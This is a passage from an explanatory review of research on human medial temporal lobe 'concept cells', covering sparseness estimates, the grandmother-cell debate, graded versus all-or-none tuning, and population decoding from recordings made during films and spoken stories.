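| A strict threshold excludes weaker responses | Too low | 0.54% rises to 1.2% with a threshold of three standard deviations |

Silent neurons could affect the estimate most. In the rat hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons lie close enough to a four-wire electrode to be recorded, but researchers typically identify only one to five of them. If the missing neurons are healthy and fire only in response to something the experiment doesn't include, the true fraction of neurons that respond to each concept is much lower than the estimate.

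Magyar and Collins calculated how the estimates would change if there were ten times as many neurons as the recordings detect. The smaller group would shrink from 7% to 0.7% of the total, but its sparseness would stay at 2.6%, because its neurons respond often enough to be detected. The sparseness of the larger group would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Nobody knows whether ten is the right factor for these electrodes in people.

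The effect of multi-units is smaller and easier to estimate. If a unit contains two neurons that each respond to 0.1% of pictures, the unit responds to about 0.2%. Magyar and Collins assumed that 34% of units were single neurons, as in the 2005 recordings, and that the rest contained two neurons each. On those assumptions, 96% of hippocampal neurons respond to 0.06% of pictures and 4% respond to 2.4%. Real multi-units may contain more than two neurons, which would lower the figures further.

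The bias from familiar pictures depends on whom they show. Rey and colleagues report that pictures of the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers they meet in hospital are the most likely to draw a response, followed by pictures of celebrities and then strangers. They infer that more neurons represent things that matter more to a person. If so, the number of neurons varies from concept to concept, and a person's daughter may activate many times more of their neurons than an actor they have seen once.

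The estimate from Waydo and colleagues could be too high or too low. They call it an upper bound because the silent neurons and the familiar pictures raise it, but other biases lower it. When they repeated the analysis without half of the unresponsive units, in case those neurons had some unrelated function, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. They considered this bias small, but correcting for it raises the estimate by two thirds. The upward biases are probably larger, mostly because of the silent neurons, but nobody has measured the relevant quantities in people.

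Alternatively, the neurons may signal how recent or familiar a picture is rather than what it shows. Waydo and colleagues point out that each neuron would then respond to the same share of pictures but a different number of things. It might respond to one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is currently tracking, rather than to dozens out of tens of thousands.

Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for such memory responses in recordings from 55 patients, who had to tell pictures they had seen earlier from new ones. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few remembered pictures, old pictures should produce more extreme spike counts than new ones. The recordings from 736 hippocampal neurons showed this difference, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the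 highest 0.25% of counts. But the difference within the hippocampus was not statistically significant (p = 0.070), and the contrast with the amygdala was barely significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also chose the 0.25% cutoff themselves, so its closeness to Waydo and colleagues' estimate is not evidence for that estimate.

### A measure that gives much higher numbers

Some papers report a sparseness of 30% or more for neurons in similar parts of the brain. Much of the disagreement comes from a different definition, which Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced. It uses a neuron's average firing rate for each picture and needs no threshold:

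sparseness = (mean rate)² / mean of (rate²)

The sparseness measure equals the share of pictures that activate a neuron if the neuron fires at one fixed rate for those pictures and not at all for the others. The result can be very different if the neuron also fires a little for the remaining pictures.

If a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for one picture and one spike per second for 99 others, its mean rate is (20 + 99)/100 = 1.19, and the mean of its squared rates is (400 + 99)/100 = 4.99. Its Treves–Rolls sparseness is therefore 1.19²/4.99, or 28%. Sparseness can also be measured as the share of pictures that raise the neuron's rate above a threshold, which is 1% for any threshold between the two rates. If the background rate were 0.1 spikes per second instead of one, the Treves–Rolls figure would fall to about 2%, although the neuron would still respond only to the same picture.

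Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied this measure to monkey temporal visual cortex neurons, most of which responded mainly to faces. With 68 pictures, the average was 65%. It dropped to 33% when they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing, so background firing greatly affects the measure in real data too. These neurons probably respond more broadly than human MTL neurons, but comparing 33% with 0.54% greatly exaggerates the difference.

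Magyar and Collins show that when strong responses are rare enough, the Treves–Rolls figure depends almost entirely on how much the weak firing varies, so they consider it misleading for concept cells. It does have the advantage of including weaker firing, which a threshold measure ignores even though it may carry information. The threshold measure is better for estimating how many neurons respond strongly to a concept, but it can't show how many carry any information about it.

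*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* uses "sparseness" in a third sense. It trained a program to identify a picture's category from the firing of hippocampal neurons, and defined sparseness as the share of neurons that the program did not use, so a higher number means a sparser code. The averages for the five categories were between 19% and 28%, so the program used most of the neurons. Categories are much broader than single concepts, and a neuron can help to identify a category without ever responding strongly enough to cross a threshold.

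### Are concept cells grandmother cells?

In 2008, Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued against reading their results to mean that only one neuron represents each thing, and a rough calculation supports them. If just one neuron in a billion represented each thing, a session that recorded 100 neurons and showed 100 pictures would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including both a neuron and the picture it responds to. But researchers find responsive neurons in nearly every patient.

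A weaker definition allows many neurons for each thing, as in Lettvin's story, but each neuron still represents only one thing. No experiment with a limited set of pictures can prove that a neuron represents only one thing, and some units clearly respond to more than one. Rey and colleagues give examples of units that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, the Eiffel Tower and the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and Prince William and Kate Middleton a month before their wedding. The two things in each pair are related, so a defender of grandmother cells could say that the neuron represents something broader, such as the Jedi or the royal couple. But if any two things that a neuron responds to can count as one broader concept, no result could refute the idea.

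The number of responses is a better test. If each neuron responded to exactly one of 10,000 to 30,000 equally represented things, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would produce between 0.1 and 0.4 responses on average. Waydo and colleagues found at least 16. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, a chapter that favors the idea of such cells, also acknowledges that researchers seem to find them too often.

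Familiar pictures could account for part of the excess if far more neurons represent them than represent other things. Another possibility is that one picture brings several concepts to mind. Magyar and Collins express this as a formula:

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per neuron) / total concepts

Some researchers think that a person's concepts, including memories of particular events, could easily number in the hundreds of thousands or millions. With a million concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the number of concepts a picture activates multiplied by the number each neuron represents must equal 600. If a picture activates 20 concepts, each neuron represents 30. For each neuron to represent only one, the picture would have to activate 600 concepts at once, which seems implausible.

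If people have only 10,000 concepts, however, the product for these neurons is just 6. A picture of Aniston might well bring to mind *Friends*, Brad Pitt and a few other things, so most hippocampal neurons could then represent one concept each. This account fits the smaller group much less well, because a sparseness of 2.4% gives a product of 240 even with 10,000 concepts. A strictly local code is therefore hard to defend for the neurons that produce most of the responses, but the data don't rule it out for the majority, which respond rarely.

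The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, the best-known defender of a local code, complains in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that critics keep attacking a theory nobody holds. In his version, single neurons represent only familiar things. David Plaut and James McClelland had objected that the brain can't have a neuron for one particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers answers that it needs one only if McClelland can tell that tulip from others, and that otherwise a neuron for tulips in general is enough.

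Bowers makes the same objection to a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. The study found that neurons in monkeys' visual cortex each respond to one dimension of facial appearance, so that about 200 of them together can identify a face. The monkeys had never met the people in the pictures, so a theory about familiar faces doesn't predict a neuron for each face. *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (Bowers, Martin and Gale, 2019) extends this criticism to other studies that used unfamiliar pictures.

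This is a fair criticism of those experiments, but it doesn't apply to the human recordings. For those, researchers deliberately chose familiar people and places and still found more responses than a strictly local code predicts.

Bowers has another reply that does apply to them. He argues that a neuron can fire for things similar to the one it represents, as long as it fires most for that thing and the brain identifies the thing only when the firing passes some threshold. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes him as saying that the neuron "does not directly contribute to the representation of anything else". A neuron could then respond to both Aniston and Kudrow while representing only Aniston. The researchers' threshold of five standard deviations has no special meaning for the brain, so the brain's own threshold might be higher.

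To test this, researchers would need to know how other neurons use the signal, which counting responses can't show. If those neurons use the cell's firing as evidence for Kudrow as well as for Aniston, the cell helps represent both.

Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, argue that Bowers takes too narrow a view of distributed codes, because these codes can also contain highly selective neurons. Magyar and Collins describe one such code, which Wayne Wickelgren called a "chunk assembly". A small set of neurons represents each concept, but no neuron in the set stands for a feature of the concept, and each neuron also belongs to the sets for several other concepts. In a test with only 100 pictures, such a neuron would usually look just like a grandmother cell.

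Part of the dispute is about words. Bowers counts a sparse code as a kind of distributed code, whereas Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, note that neuroscientists often treat the two as opposites. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman place local and distributed codes on one continuum and propose describing a code by its measured sparseness. This would avoid many arguments about labels, but two codes with the same sparseness can still work differently. A neuron that responds to 30 closely related things and one that responds to 30 unrelated things would be rated equally sparse, although only the first neuron's firing would give the rest of the brain much information on its own.

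## Do concept cells respond all-or-none or by degrees?

Most sparseness estimates count a neuron as either responding to a picture or not, but a neuron that responds strongly to one actress might also respond weakly to people who resemble her. If concept cells are all-or-none, their firing shows only whether one of the few things they respond to is present, whereas graded firing would also show how closely that thing resembles the one they respond to most strongly.

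### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's firing changes as some property of the stimulus changes. A neuron early in the visual pathway, for example, might fire most when an edge is at one angle and less as the edge rotates away from it. For a concept cell, the property would be the stimulus's distance in meaning from the cell's preferred concept.

Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to violins, and researchers show the patient pictures of things less and less like a violin. The table gives the average number of spikes for each picture under each of the two views.

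| Picture | Graded neuron | All-or-none neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | 10 | 10 |
| Cello | 9 | 10 |
| Guitar | 7 | 10 |
| Piano | 4 | 1 |
| Radio | 2 | 1 |
| Hammer | 1 | 1 |

The graded neuron's curve slopes down, while the all-or-none neuron's curve is shaped like a box. But if researchers count only responses of six spikes or more, both neurons appear to respond only to the violin, cello and guitar. The two neurons also look the same if the experiment includes only a violin and a hammer. To tell them apart, researchers need to show things of intermediate similarity to the violin and compare how strongly the neuron fires to each.

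### Different pictures of one person

The main evidence for all-or-none responses comes from *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020). Rey and colleagues tested six patients in Buenos Aires. After a screening session, they chose a few people or things that had drawn responses, and used three pictures of each one, its written name and its spoken name. They presented each picture and name 30 times, because the usual six showings of each picture are too few to compare two responses reliably. Of 450 units, 35 responded, seven of them to more than one person or thing, which gave 47 pairs of a unit and a person or thing it responded to.

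For each pair of pictures of the same person, the researchers measured the difference in firing. They shuffled the labels of the showings 1,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference that large. When both pictures had passed the response threshold, the strength of firing differed significantly in only 20% of pairs, and the start time of firing differed in 8%.

They also trained a program to identify, from the spikes in a single showing, which picture the patient was seeing. It did better than chance for seven of the 35 units. For one hippocampal unit, it chose correctly among three pictures of the same woman 30% of the time, while chance was 33%.

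A neuron's responses to a picture of a person and to their name differed more often than its responses to two pictures of them. The strength of firing differed between a picture and the written name in 35% of pairs, and between a picture and the spoken name in 37%. Onset times differed in about half the pairs. A neuron's firing may therefore help distinguish seeing a person from reading or hearing their name, even when it can't distinguish two photographs of that person.

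Finding no significant difference between two responses doesn't prove that they are equal. One unit's firing rose from 3.7 to 14.2 spikes per second (standard deviation 5.7) when the patient saw the actor Jackie Chan, or read or heard his name. If firing varied that much between showings, a comparison of two sets of 30 showings would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 4 spikes per second, nearly 40% of the unit's rise above baseline. The experiment is good evidence that most units don't respond very differently to different pictures of one person, but it could easily have missed modest differences.

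Rey and colleagues also called the code "nearly binary", because most stimuli either brought a unit close to its maximum response or left it at baseline. But each session included only a few people or things, which the researchers had chosen because they activated neurons, not because they were similar to one another. The sessions could therefore have missed intermediate responses to similar people or things.

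Some responses also fell in between. The 47 combinations involved 235 pictures and names, and the responses to 134 of these passed a threshold of five standard deviations above baseline. The researchers lowered the threshold to four because some of the excluded responses looked real, and another 25 passed.

A second comparison is harder to reconcile with graded tuning. Rey and colleagues used recordings from an earlier study, in which 37 units had responded to more than one picture. They compared the units' responses to 208 pairs of pictures showing different people or things, and firing strength differed significantly in only 14% of the pairs. If tuning were graded, a neuron should usually fire more for one picture in such a pair than for the other.

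However, the comparison included a pair only if both pictures had passed the threshold. For the graded violin neuron, that would keep the responses of 10, 9 and 7 spikes and exclude those of 4 and 2, where the decline is most obvious. Many of the pairs also showed closely associated people or things, which would make similar responses more likely.

### Measuring distance in meaning

To draw a tuning curve for concepts, researchers need to measure how far apart the concepts are. They often use a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. A program learns the numbers from a large collection of text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, a study of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, used an embedding with 300 numbers for each word, in which "rain" is closer to "clouds" than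 to "dad".

A common measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin:

distance(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of numbers in the same positions, and |*a*| is the length of arrow *a*. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers per word, with rain at (4, 3), clouds at (3, 4) and dad at (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5. The distance from rain to clouds is 1 − (12 + 12)/25 = 0.04, and the distance from rain to dad is 1 − (16 − 9)/25 = 0.72.

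Researchers can place a picture in such a space using the word for what it shows, so all photographs of a violin have the same position, however different they look. Researchers can instead use an image embedding, such as the space of visual features that Cao and colleagues used for faces. Distance then depends largely on appearance.

An embedding learned from public text also lacks the patient's own associations. It might place the patient's sister far from the café where they always meet, although the two are closely linked in the patient's memory. A neuron that responds to both would then seem to have two separate response peaks.

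### Choosing pictures while recording

Researchers usually choose the pictures before an experiment, so few of them may be close in meaning to whatever a neuron prefers. To solve this problem, Karkowski, Kehl and colleagues (2025) used a closed-loop procedure in *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. Their program analysed the spikes while the patient was still looking at pictures. When a neuron responded to a picture, the program chose new ones according to how similar in meaning they were to that picture.

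The researchers found that concept cells respond by degrees, following semantic tuning curves. The curves varied in width and steepness, and were steepest in the hippocampus. This could explain why hippocampal neurons so often look all-or-none, because an ordinary set of pictures would rarely include one that fell on the steep slope and produced an intermediate response.

Of the evidence on this question, this experiment comes closest to the test needed in the violin example. But averaging the responses of many all-or-none neurons can produce a smooth curve. If some violin neurons stop responding after the cello, others after the guitar and others after the piano, each neuron's curve is box-shaped, but the average slopes down gradually. The case for graded tuning therefore depends on the curves of individual neurons.

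Choosing a picture because it drew a strong response can also create a false slope. Part of that response was probably due to chance, so the next pictures will tend to draw weaker responses even if the neuron's true response to them is the same. Researchers can avoid this by showing the original picture again and using the new responses to it.

Karkowski and colleagues also compared three models of which pictures produce similar activity across the whole population of neurons. In a categorical model, similarity depends only on whether two things belong to the same category, such as food. In a network-based model, concepts are linked points, and similarity depends on the distance along the links. In a vector model, similarity depends on continuous distance in an embedding. This last type fitted the recordings best.

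This result shows that the population's activity changes gradually with meaning, but individual neurons could still respond all-or-none. Suppose 1,000 all-or-none neurons respond to violins. If 900 of them also respond to cellos, 600 to guitars and 200 to pianos, the population's response changes gradually even though each neuron is either on or off.

In *Concept cells in the temporal pole and the posterior cingulate cortex*, Dornier, Reddy and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method outside the MTL. They reported concept cells in both regions and used distances derived from a language model to test whether neurons in the temporal pole respond similarly to things with similar meanings.

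### Meaning in weak responses

Responses too weak to pass the usual threshold provide further evidence against a strict on-off code. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, a 2019 study from Bonn, researchers showed ten pictures from each of ten categories, such as clothes, birds and musical instruments, ten times each. For every picture, they listed how far each unit's firing rose or fell from its baseline, then measured how strongly the lists for each pair of pictures correlated.

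Pictures from the same category produced more similar activity than pictures from different categories in every part of the MTL. A program that grouped pictures by the similarity of their amygdala activity recovered the ten categories, except that it placed one computer picture closer to the musical instruments. Activity in the hippocampus also separated natural things from man-made ones. Four simple measures of image similarity did not produce these groups, although more complex visual features might have.

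The researchers then repeated the analysis without the units that had responded to at least one picture. The remaining units had not responded to anything by the usual criterion, but their activity was still more similar for pictures from the same category than for pictures from different categories. Some of the firing that researchers treat as background must therefore carry information about the picture.

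One hippocampal unit responded most strongly to clothes. Its fifth-strongest response, to a jean jacket, didn't pass the threshold but was probably real, since the unit responded more strongly to other clothes. An all-or-none description would group the jacket with pictures that had no effect.

Four years later, the Bonn researchers used these recordings again in *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (Reber, Mackay and colleagues, 2023). They selected 211 units that responded to at least four pictures and ranked the pictures for each unit by how much it had fired in response. Average firing fell from the first rank to the fourth, which they took as support for semantic tuning curves.

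But ranking produces a falling curve even if a neuron responds equally to all four pictures, because chance always puts some averages above others. If such a neuron varied as much as the Jackie Chan unit, the expected gap between its highest and lowest averages would be about 3.7 spikes per second after ten showings of each picture. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their effect of rank arises "by design". They could have avoided the problem by using half of the showings to rank the pictures and the other half to measure the responses.

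The paper's main finding is that a picture often drew less firing when the picture just before it came from the same category. In the amygdala, this reduction was about 11% of a unit's maximum firing for its second most effective picture, but there was no reduction for its most effective one. The response to a given picture therefore isn't fixed, but the averages don't show whether the neurons fired a little less each time or more often failed to respond.

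### Faces and objects that look alike

Shuo Wang's group proposed that some of these neurons are tuned to appearance. In the group's 2025 study of faces, Cao and colleagues showed patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of 1,577 neurons, 155 responded selectively to particular people, 53 to one person and 102 to several. For 42 of those 102, all the people they responded to fell within a single region of the space of visual features.

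Appearance and meaning are difficult to separate because patients tended to rate similar-looking celebrities as more closely related (average correlation 0.40). The researchers used such ratings to classify 62 neurons. The responses of 16 neurons varied only with visual similarity, 6 only with conceptual association, 21 with both and 19 with neither.

Cao and colleagues also tested the account with photographs of strangers, whom the patients knew nothing about. For 26 neurons, some of the strangers' faces fell within the region identified using the celebrity photographs. On average, the neurons fired more to these faces than to strangers' faces outside the region. The effect was small, but it is hard to explain by the patients' knowledge of the people.

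Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that patients saw each photograph only once and that a threshold of two standard deviations could allow many false positives. They also point out that the regions have irregular shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. These criticisms are reasonable, but each celebrity appeared in ten photographs, so the evidence that a neuron responded to a person didn't depend on a single showing.

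They also argue that the neurons fire too late to take part in visual perception, citing a latency of 438 milliseconds, but that figure is for the neurons that responded to only one person. The neurons tuned to similar-looking faces responded after 264 milliseconds, and those that followed conceptual associations responded after 387. This order fits the idea that some MTL neurons represent appearance before others represent meaning.

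The group found a similar pattern for objects in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (Cao, Brunner and colleagues, 2025). Of the 82 neurons that responded to several categories of object, 45 responded to categories that fell within one region of visual space. Neurons that responded to a single category had narrower regions.

These experiments show that MTL neurons respond differently from the visual areas that send them input. In visual areas, many responses rise steadily along a direction in the space, for example from natural to artificial objects. Cao and colleagues found this pattern in 2026 at 85 of 201 visually responsive recording sites in the fusiform gyrus, part of the visual cortex. Only 3.2% of the MTL neurons in the 2025 object study showed it, below the 5% expected by chance. So if MTL neurons respond by degrees, they probably do so only within or around a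 small region of the space.

The experiments can't show whether firing is constant inside that region and drops suddenly at its edge. The researchers smooth each neuron's response map before looking for a region, which would blur any sharp edge. They then draw the border with a statistical cutoff, which would produce a border even if firing declined gradually.

### Do the results conflict?

The "binary" and "graded" results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Rey and colleagues mainly compared responses to pictures of the same person. These pictures share a meaning, so a semantic tuning curve also predicts similar responses to them. Karkowski and colleagues compared responses to different concepts. One neuron could show both patterns if it responded equally to every photograph of a violin, slightly less to a cello and much less to a piano.

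The disagreement is about whether a neuron responds equally strongly to the different concepts that activate it. Rey and colleagues found that these responses usually have similar strengths, but they excluded the weaker ones. The Bonn recordings show that weaker responses also carry information about meaning. These recordings and the closed-loop experiment make graded tuning more likely than a strict on-off code, at least for many MTL neurons.

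But a smooth semantic curve probably doesn't describe every neuron. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe one that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who played Rocky's opponents in the *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. General similarity in meaning doesn't readily explain this pattern, but an association the patient had learned might.

### Telling a steep slope from a switch

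A decisive experiment would start with a closed-loop search for a neuron's preferred concept. Researchers would then choose about ten concepts, each slightly farther from it than the last, and present each one 30 times in each of three forms. The 900 presentations would take about 45 minutes at the usual screening pace. The recording would need to isolate a single neuron, because two all-or-none neurons recorded together could produce an intermediate response.

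The forms should include pictures that look different, so that distance in meaning doesn't simply follow distance in appearance. If the neuron also responds to names, written words would be a better control.

The most informative results would come from individual showings of concepts that produce intermediate responses on average. Suppose the violin neuron fires an average of four spikes for a piano. If its responses are graded, it would usually fire around four. If they are all-or-none but unreliable for pianos, it could have the same average by firing about ten spikes in a third of the showings and about one in the rest.

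If spikes occur at random around the expected rate, the variance of the spike count equals its average, so the graded neuron would have a variance of 4. The all-or-none neuron would have a variance of 22, because switching between its two levels adds (1/3)(2/3)(10 − 1)² = 18. Real neurons usually vary more than this model assumes, but 30 showings of each form should often be enough to tell whether the counts form one group or two.

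The neuron would be graded if the counts formed one group whose average fell steadily with distance. It would be all-or-none, at the spacing of the concepts tested, if the counts formed two groups or if firing dropped from full strength to baseline between neighbouring concepts. Firing could still follow a steeper slope between those two concepts, but this would make no practical difference if the patient had no concept in between.

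## How much do the other neurons carry?

Most recorded neurons do not qualify as concept cells. In the 2005 experiment, 87% of units did not respond to any picture. But a neuron that fails the test for a response may still fire slightly more for some things than for others, and these slight differences can add up across many neurons to a reliable signal. Concept cells may therefore be only the most noticeable part of the code.

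### Adding up weak signals

To look for such a signal, researchers use a decoder, a program that works out from the firing of many neurons what a patient is seeing or hearing. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each neuron's spike count, *x*, by a weight, *w*, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A decoder trained to detect whether a certain woman is on screen classifies her as present when the score is above a cutoff. Neurons that fire more when she appears get positive weights, and those that fire less get negative ones. Researchers fit the weights on one part of the recording and test the decoder on another, because a decoder with hundreds of weights can easily fit patterns that arose by chance.

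Suppose each neuron fires 5.4 spikes on average when the woman is on screen and 5.0 when she isn't, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. If researchers compare 30 moments of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 spikes, which is larger than the true difference of 0.4. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only about 12% of the time, and at the 0.1% level less than 1% of the time, so nearly all of these neurons would look unresponsive.

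The spikes of 100 such neurons add up to an average of 540 when she is on screen and 500 when she isn't. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √100 = 20. A cutoff of 520 is one standard deviation from each average, so the decoder is right 84% of the time.

Real neurons don't vary independently, because a lapse of attention, for example, can affect many at once. The last column of the table shows what happens if the random variation of every pair of neurons has a correlation of just 0.01.

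| Neurons | Correct answers, independent neurons | Correct answers, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 69% | 67% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% |
| 400 | 98% | 81% |

With this correlation, no number of neurons could do better than 84%. Researchers often pool neurons from different patients, whose brains don't share such variation, so a pooled population may give a more accurate decoder than the same number of neurons from one brain.

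### Responses to a quarter of the objects

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*, argue that even the neurons that respond are usually not very selective. Their patients looked at pictures and names and decided whether each stood for a person or for an animal or landmark. According to Medical Xpress' *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (2015), each person or thing appeared in four versions, and patients saw each version six times.

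The researchers analysed 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one, compared with 30% and 19% in the amygdala. False alarms alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern. If all neurons had the same independent chance of responding to each object, and 54% responded to none, as in the hippocampus, about a third would respond to exactly one object and only about an eighth to several. The responses were instead concentrated in some neurons, much as Magyar and Collins found in other recordings.

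Valdez and colleagues report that neurons encoded 26% of objects on average. This average probably covers only neurons that encoded at least one object, because otherwise the neurons that encoded several objects would have had to encode nearly all of them. If so, the average across all neurons would be about 12%, still more than 20 times the 0.54% that Waydo and colleagues estimated. A less strict test for a response could explain some of the difference.

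Medical Xpress reports that only one of 1,532 recorded neurons, a total that presumably includes some left out of the main analysis, behaved like the concept cells in earlier studies. The researchers suggest that repetition explains the difference. Patients in some earlier experiments saw the same picture up to 50 times, and memorizing it might have made neurons more selective. People rarely see the same image that often in ordinary life, so a selective response might be partly a product of the experiment.

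But repetition can't easily explain the 2005 results, because patients saw each picture only six times in a session, and many of the pictures in the second session were new to them. Later experiments showed pictures more times, but researchers chose those pictures because neurons had already responded to them during screening.

The lack of a screening session is a more likely explanation. Even at the rate found in 2005 with screening, only about 12 of 1,532 units would respond to both pictures and a name. Valdez and colleagues used a single session, so they couldn't choose objects that had already activated a patient's neurons, and they should have found fewer such cells. Their results are good evidence that broadly responsive neurons are common in the MTL, but weak evidence that highly selective ones are rare.

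### Following characters through a film

In daily life, people and places don't appear one at a time on a blank screen, so Gerken and colleagues, in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, analysed the neuronal recordings that Darcher and colleagues made public in July 2026. The recordings were made while people watched the romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*. The researchers labelled each frame by which main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether the camera angle or scene had just changed.

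They first looked for individual neurons that fired more when a character appeared after at least a second off screen. Only 46 of the 2,286 units (2%) responded to Summer, the female lead. Changes of camera angle had a much larger effect, and 193 of the 373 units in the parahippocampal cortex (52%) responded to them.

Next, they trained a decoder on all the units together, using the spikes from 800 milliseconds before a frame to 800 milliseconds after it. The main decoder was a recurrent neural network, which can use the order of the spikes, but a linear decoder did just as well for characters and locations.

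The researchers measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses. If *p* is the share of frames the decoder gets right and *c* is the share it would get right by chance, kappa = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Kappa is 0 for chance performance and 1 for perfect performance.

| What the decoder had to detect | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Any person | 0.36 |
| Indoors or outdoors | 0.31 |
| Summer | 0.31 |
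| Tom, the male lead | 0.23 |
| Change of scene | 0.20 |
| Change of camera angle | 0.18 |

Summer is on screen in about half of the frames, so a kappa of 0.31 means the decoder was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still far from reliable. Most individual neurons performed close to chance.

The result also depends heavily on how researchers split the film into training and test data. When Gerken and colleagues assigned frames at random, kappa for Summer rose to 0.99. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and so is the brain activity around them, so the test data nearly matched the training data. The figures in the table come from a stricter test that left a 32-second gap between training and test segments.

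Decoding Summer from the amygdala alone worked nearly as well as using the whole population, while the hippocampus reached only 0.09. The hippocampus had yielded the most concept cells in 2005, so this low score suggests that the film decoder was using something other than the usual concept-cell responses.

### Removing the responsive neurons

To test whether decoding depended mainly on the 46 responsive units, the researchers removed them and trained a new decoder on the rest. It detected Summer about as well as before. But removing the responsive units clearly reduced accuracy in detecting changes of camera angle. Gerken and colleagues concluded that the MTL represents characters with a population code, whereas specific neurons signal visual transitions.

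However, removing 46 units leaves 98% of the population. If the remaining units carry much of the same information, accuracy will hardly change, even if each of the 46 was unusually informative. A fairer test compares the responsive units with an equal number of unresponsive ones. The two groups did about equally well within individual regions, but the responsive units did clearly better across the whole MTL.

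The researchers also ranked the units by how much weight a linear decoder gave them. The 500 highest-ranked units gave a kappa of 0.38, higher than the full population's, probably because the others added mostly noise. One reviewer of the paper pointed out that just 50 units still gave 0.33. So the information about Summer was spread unevenly across thousands of neurons, and about 2% of them were enough to recover most of it.

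Yet few of the useful units were among those that had responded to Summer. 78 units were in the top 500 of all five rankings, whereas independent random selections would share about one. Some agreement was inevitable because the rankings used overlapping parts of the film. Few of the 78 had counted as responsive, and their firing did not clearly rise when Summer appeared.

The definition of a response may be part of the explanation. Another reviewer asked whether units that fired less when a character appeared had counted as responsive, and Gerken and colleagues replied that they had tested only for increases. A decoder can use a decrease just as well, so some of the "unresponsive" units may have responded clearly by firing less. The test also covered only the first second after a character appeared, while the decoder could use any moment when the character was on screen.

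The reviewers raised several other problems:

- The test showed whether a unit responded to Summer, but not whether it responded to her alone. Units that fire for every character would be poor at telling when she is present.
- The analysis did not fully control for simple visual features such as motion, which may differ between scenes with and without her.
- Some labels overlap. The researchers could also decode whether Summer was part of a scene even if she was out of shot, but most of those scenes show her at some point.

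The most important objection was that none of the responses to characters were strong. The reviewer who raised it cited a 2007 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, in which patients looked at pictures of famous people. A decoder's accuracy in identifying the pictures depended on the responsive neurons, and the unresponsive ones added nothing. The reviewer argued that results from a film that evoked no strong responses can't show that a decoder wouldn't need them if they were present.

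Gerken and colleagues accepted much of this. They had chosen the film because its actors were relatively unfamiliar to German audiences, which they agreed could explain the weak responses. A decoder might well rely on concept cells if the patients knew the actors. The experiment therefore shows that the MTL can carry information about a person without strong concept-cell responses, but not that such responses matter little when they occur.

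Bowers could make a similar objection, since his theory predicts selective neurons only for familiar people. But Summer was no longer a stranger to the patients by the end of the 83-minute film, and the 2009 experiment suggests that selective responses can form within a day or two. Comparing the first and last parts of the film could show whether selective responses to her developed as patients got to know her.

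### Word meaning in stories

Concepts come even faster in spoken stories. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes recordings of 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. The stories contained 7,346 words and lasted 47 minutes, so a new word began about every 0.4 seconds.

The researchers represented each noun by its embedding in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used a linear model to predict each neuron's firing from 100 numbers that summarised the embedding. They could also use the neurons' firing to estimate which word a patient had heard.

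The researchers also compared the distances between words in GPT-2's embedding space with the distances between the patterns of hippocampal activity those words produced. If "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "teapot" in the embedding space, for example, its activity pattern should also be more similar to that of "wolf". The two sets of distances were correlated, and the correlation grew as the researchers included more neurons. They take this as a sign that each neuron carries partial information about many words.

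Related experiments suggest that this code extends beyond one way of presenting words. In *Mirror manifolds*, researchers recorded patients during conversations and found that hippocampal neurons carried information about the meaning of words the patients both spoke and heard. A 2026 paper in Cell, *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations in human hippocampal neurons*, extended the work to bilingual people. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that the neurons organise meaning in a way that is not specific to either language, which the sounds of the words can't easily explain.

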